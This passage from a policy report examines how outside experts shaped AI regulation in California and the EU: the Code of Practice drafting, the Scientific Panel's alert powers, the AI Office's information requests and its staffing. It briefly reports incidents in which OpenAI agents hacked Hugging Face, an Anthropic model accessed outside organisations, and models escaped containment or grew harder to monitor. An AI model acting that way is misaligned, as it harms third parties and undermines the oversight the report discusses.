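The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its proposals. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents, and officials could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to build more capable AI. Newsom had signed two laws to prepare for outside checks. One set up a framework for independent verification bodies, and the other created a register of AI auditors.

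The second group's proposals go well beyond those of 2025. The hack is a good reason for that, since it had made a hypothetical danger real. But Newsom had again set the question, asking this group to explore how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models, and OpenAI had already called for a stronger law. Cal OES also took part this time, so the officials who receive incident reports could say what they would need to handle more of them.

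The first group's biggest advantage was that the governor who asked for its advice also decided whether to sign the resulting bill. The new proposals lack this advantage. Newsom's term ends in early January 2027, so any bill based on them will go to a successor who did not ask for the advice.

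## Outside experts and the European Union's AI Office

The European Union gave outside experts a stronger position than California did, where the governor was free to ignore the experts' advice. It asked a small group of them to write the Code of Practice, which explains how AI companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. It later appointed 60 experts to a Scientific Panel, which can formally warn officials about a dangerous model.

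### What the AI Act requires

Since August 2025 the Act has placed duties on "providers", the companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

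The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces these rules. For the first year it could not penalise anyone. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). McNeil reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) that the Commission can also interview a company's staff and cut off its access to the EU market.

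The UK institute and the US centre have no such statutory power. Findings by the Office's staff also have a clearer use, because the Commission can act on them without asking a minister for a new law.

However, the Act describes providers' duties only in general terms. It doesn't specify which tests make an evaluation adequate or which risks a company must look for. Legislators left those details to a code of practice and told the AI Office to have one ready by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by that August, the Commission could write common rules itself.

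### Thirteen authors

In September 2024 the Office chose 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to draft the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Rishi Bommasani, later a lead author of California's report. They divided into four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, ways to reduce risk, and how companies govern themselves.

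Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, universities, campaign groups and national authorities took part in the opening meeting. Drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants commented on each one, and the drafters decided what to change. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

The outside experts were in an unusually strong position because, unlike a specialist consulted at clearance, they wrote the options themselves, and companies and campaigners commented on them. But the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to judge whether the code was adequate, and each company could choose whether to sign.

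### A shorter list of risks

The authors' hardest choices included which systemic risks every signatory would have to assess. The first draft listed six:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over AI;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

Companies wanted a shorter code that stayed closer to the Act's wording. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a separate list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Civil society groups objected, and so did several politicians who had negotiated the Act. They told the Commission that the code was making duties to protect fundamental rights optional.

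The final text was a compromise. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a structured process to identify other risks from their models, including risks to fundamental rights. This restored some of what critics of the third draft had lost, but a company that follows the process can still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model.

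The final code also no longer lists the automation of AI research separately, treating it instead as a capability that can contribute to other risks. Companies must still consider it, but the decision not to list it separately looks more questionable since the UK institute's directors warned in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up AI development.

The list has continued to shape the Office's work. In the summer of 2026, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised for specialists in the same four risks, and then in other dangers to people's health, safety and rights or to society. The Scientific Panel organised its first work along similar lines, adding evaluation methods and wider social risks.

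The final code also kept a requirement that California's legislators had dropped. Outside evaluators must test a model that poses systemic risk unless the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or can show that the model is as safe as one already tested. The first exception could become a loophole if few qualified evaluators exist. To address this, the Office held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent, and summarised it in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

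### Signatories and critics

The Commission and the AI Board accepted the code as adequate on 1 August 2025. By then about two dozen companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

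Industry objected to parts of the Act as well as to the code. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause or grace period. The EU's "AI Omnibus" law later postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or, for systems built into regulated products, August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The rules on general-purpose models kept their original dates, so the code's critics got no delay.

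Civil society groups had the opposite worry, that companies had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which track corporate lobbying, complained in spring 2025 that developers had their own workshops with the code's drafters while other participants had fewer opportunities to speak. The Act partly explains the difference, because it lets the Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while campaigners, academics and others may "support the process". The advantage may still have helped companies obtain the shorter list of risks.

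Campaigners also had to wait for a formal role after the code was finished. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum with members from civil society, industry and universities, and applications closed in September 2025. In April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers asked for a timetable. They called the forum the only formal way for civil society to take part in implementing the Act, according to *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Commission appointed the forum's members on 1 June.

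Meta thought the code asked too much, while campaigners thought companies had weakened it. This suggests that neither side controlled the text, which is some evidence of the authors' independence, though it doesn't prove that they got the balance right. They still had to write something that companies would sign, because a code without OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have had little effect in its first year.

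### The Scientific Panel

Setting up the Scientific Panel took much longer than writing the code. The Commission published the legal act creating the panel on 10 March 2025 and invited applications from 16 June to 14 September, but didn't appoint the 60 members until 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began.

To keep the scientific panel independent, its members can't work for, or have a contract with, a company that provides general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Members need a doctorate or equivalent experience, and the Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) required 80% of them to come from the EU or the four countries of the European Free Trade Association. Fifty of the 60 members are nationals of those countries. The others include Americans, Canadians, Britons, an Australian and a Chinese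 researcher. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as their chair.

Four of the code's authors also joined the panel: Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. They can explain the intended meaning of particular phrases to officials. They may also be slower to notice the code's faults, though they are a small minority of the panel.

The panel's strongest formal tool is the "qualified alert", which it can send under the Act when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, as Stieffatre reported in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. If it acts, it can question the company or evaluate the model.

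Two weeks is much shorter than the 90 days the US transportation secretary has to answer a safety recommendation. It is short enough to matter in the hypothetical case, where a company is three weeks from releasing a model. But the Office only has to make a decision, and it may decide to do nothing. Its decision would force ministers or companies to explain themselves only if the panel's warning and the Office's reasons became public.

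There is no public sign that the panel has sent an alert. The Commission mentions none in its description of the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, or in its account of the November meeting. An alert could be confidential. The panel also had little need to send one that summer. An alert is most useful when experts have noticed a danger that officials haven't, and by the time the panel was at work, it was public knowledge that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

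### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered how well companies protected their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations and how they monitored the use of their models. The code's safety chapter covers all these subjects. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

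A company must answer a formal request. If it doesn't, the Commission can send another, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine. Experts' questions therefore have a legal force that they lacked in most of the other cases. In Britain or the United States, a company can usually decline to answer a question it finds awkward.

The requests soon turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, Euractiv reported, whereas California's law didn't require a report. An Anthropic model had also gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

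On 9 October Virkkunen spoke at a special meeting of the panel, which discussed loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that builds more capable AI. The panel then contributed questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies for every instance in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

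The question about monitoring closely matches a subject the panel had discussed, which is fairly good evidence of instrumental use. But the Commission may have chosen the meeting's subject because it already planned to ask about it, and it hasn't published which questions came from the panel. Comparing the Office's draft requests from before and after 9 October would show how much the experts added.

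The Act may not cover the incidents themselves. It generally exempts research, testing and development that happen before a company puts a model on the market, and the hacks took place during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers conclude the Commission can't regulate such tests, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times article that called the Hugging Face hack a murky area for enforcement. The Commission can still ask whether a model already on sale has the same abilities, and whether the company's overall safety practices are adequate. But if the lawyers are right, neither the code's drafters nor the panel could bring the most serious incident of the year within the law, because only legislators can narrow the exemption.

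### Staff to read the answers

Someone has to judge the answers to these requests. In May 2024 the Commission planned for the Office to start work that June with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About half a year later, Axel Voss, a German MEP, wrote that it had around 85 staff, with only about 30 working on the Act. It had passed 100 after a year and reached the planned number by June 2026, two years late.

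The figure of 140 also overstates the Office's technical capacity, since its six units include teams for AI in health, robotics and research funding. After the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen told him that over 40 people worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A month later, Stan put the number at 36. Either way, the EU's safety unit is well under half the size of the UK institute's technical staff.

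The Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after its creation. The Office appointed a lead scientific adviser around the time enforcement began, about two years after it opened. The appointee was apparently Alessandro Abate, also a member of the panel, whose biography the Commission included in its announcement.

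Hiring rules and limited funding are the most likely reasons for the slow growth. The Office began with €46.5 million, less than half of the UK institute's initial £100 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and at least two of the Office's staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

The Commission announced 38 more people for the Office in July 2026 and invited applications for about 40 further posts during 2027. The 2027 posts depend on the EU budget, and the Commission has reserved the right to postpone or cancel them. The call is for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. The Commission hasn't said how many of the posts will go to technology specialists.

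The terms compare poorly with the UK's.

| | EU contract posts for 2027 | UK institute's technical posts |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | EU citizens only | Almost any |
| Contract | One year, extendable to six in total | Some permanent, some fixed-term |
| Pay | EU scales for contract staff | Up to £145,000, about half of it an allowance |
| Selection | Register for a general EU staff test, then wait for a matching vacancy | Technical and behavioural interviews |

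The posts are in function groups IV and III, the two grades for contract staff who do specialist and support work. The call doesn't state a salary. Applicants need satisfactory knowledge of a second EU language. Those who applied by the September deadline entered a database that the Office consults when a post becomes vacant. It may then invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test or an interview.

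The tests and common pay scales make it harder to hire friends, and officials who enforce a law against foreign companies arguably should be EU citizens. But together these rules suit people who already want a career in Brussels better than researchers with several job offers. A one-year contract also gives newcomers little time to learn how the Office works, unless it routinely extends their contracts.

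Members of parliament and campaigners have pressed the Commission on this weakness. Voss wanted at least 200 staff implementing the rules. According to Uuk, he said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November 2026 three research and advocacy organisations, joined by two MEPs, wrote to the EU's national leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those claims, including those about computing power and test results. The Commission can point out that it began using its powers within weeks and is recruiting, but this doesn't show that 40 people can verify the safety claims of every leading AI company.

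### Drafting compared with advising

The experts who drafted the code had more effect than most of the advisers in the earlier cases. Their list of risks became part of how the EU supervises AI companies, the companies agreed to follow it, and officials now ask about the subjects it covers. A government that changes its mind can't undo all this with a signature, the way Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

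The drafting role helped, but the law behind it probably mattered more. Australia's 12 experts also worked closely with the people drafting detailed rules, but ministers dropped those rules because no law required them. In Europe, legislators had already decided that companies would have duties, set a date and given the Commission the right to write rules if the code failed. Companies could dispute a draft's contents, but rejecting it wouldn't remove their duties. The American cities had similarly already decided to send a letter and needed only better wording.

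When outside experts began writing the Code of Practice, the Office had about 30 people working on the whole Act, so its own staff would have struggled to write a detailed safety standard. But the experts' role ended when they finished, and the Office then had to apply a document that outsiders had written. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still working out what the Code's Commitment 8 required. This commitment tells companies to decide who within them oversees, owns, monitors and checks risk. The study examines the wording, the surrounding law and practice in other dangerous industries, and ends with a checklist. Whoever writes such interpretations will influence what companies do, and they need not be the people who wrote the Code.

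The Scientific Panel is a weaker example of expert influence so far, partly because it is only six months old. It has had a modest effect by contributing questions to an investigation, and the Office's power to compel answers makes those questions more useful than most advice. Panel members can stay involved for as long as the Commission renews their terms, whereas those who wrote the code could influence only its text. If the panel sends an alert about a model that officials believe is safe, the Office's decision two weeks later will be much better evidence of how much influence the panel has.
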